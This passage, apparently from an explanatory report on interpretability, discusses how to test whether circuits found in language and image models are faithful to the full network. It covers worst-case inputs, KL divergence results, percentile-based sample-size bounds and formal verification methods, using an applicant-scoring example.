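Plotting faithfulness by margin can miss failures that have little to do with margin. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found romantic objects among the worst inputs for one circuit. Such inputs could be spread across every margin band, and averaging within each band would hide them.

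The results described earlier came from a demanding test, in which the replacement input could differ from the original in nearly every detail. The table gives the KL divergence between circuit and network in a less demanding test, in which the two inputs had more in common. In the task of naming the person who receives an object, for example, both inputs had the same place and object.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
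|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Completing the description of a function in code | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Giving a later year than the one in the text | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The circuit looks far better here than in the demanding test, where its mean for the naming task was 5.15. Yet its worst score is still 15 times the mean, and the inputs that produce such scores look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The network correctly predicts Stephen as the recipient, but the circuit predicts Jacob.

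The worst score in a sample is a poor guide to the worst possible score, because a larger sample could always contain a worse one. Percentiles are easier to bound. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent inputs are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper limit on the true 99th percentile with 95 percent probability. One example of a limit on the 99.9th percentile, with stricter requirements, needs 31,236 inputs.

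A test by margin can include a rough version of this without extra testing. With 90 inputs in a band, the chance that at least one comes from the worst 5 percent is $1 - 0.95^{90}$, or 99 percent, but the chance falls to 60 percent for the worst 1 percent. A lender could publish the lowest few scores in each band and their inputs, so that readers can look for a common feature.

Any single score is weak evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the full model on one input by coincidence, while computing its answer quite differently. Adding correct parts to the circuit can then worsen the match on that input. A pattern across many low scores is better evidence of a flaw than the lowest score alone.

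Later work tries to prove that a circuit is faithful instead of sampling for failures. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that checks every input within a small distance of a chosen image. Circuits selected by testing sample inputs stayed within the allowed error throughout that region in 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits selected with the proof method did so every time and were only slightly larger. But the proof method took 3 to 50 minutes on average to find a circuit, while sampling took less than a second, and the experiments covered only fairly small image models.

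These proofs apply only to the inputs they cover. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* limits its guarantee to its 1,280 prompts and includes a counterexample from outside that set. The allowed error also matters more for close decisions. If a proof guarantees that a circuit's log-odds are within 1 of the model's, the circuit must also pass applicant A, whom the model passes by 4.5, but it could still refuse applicant B, whom the model passes by 0.5.
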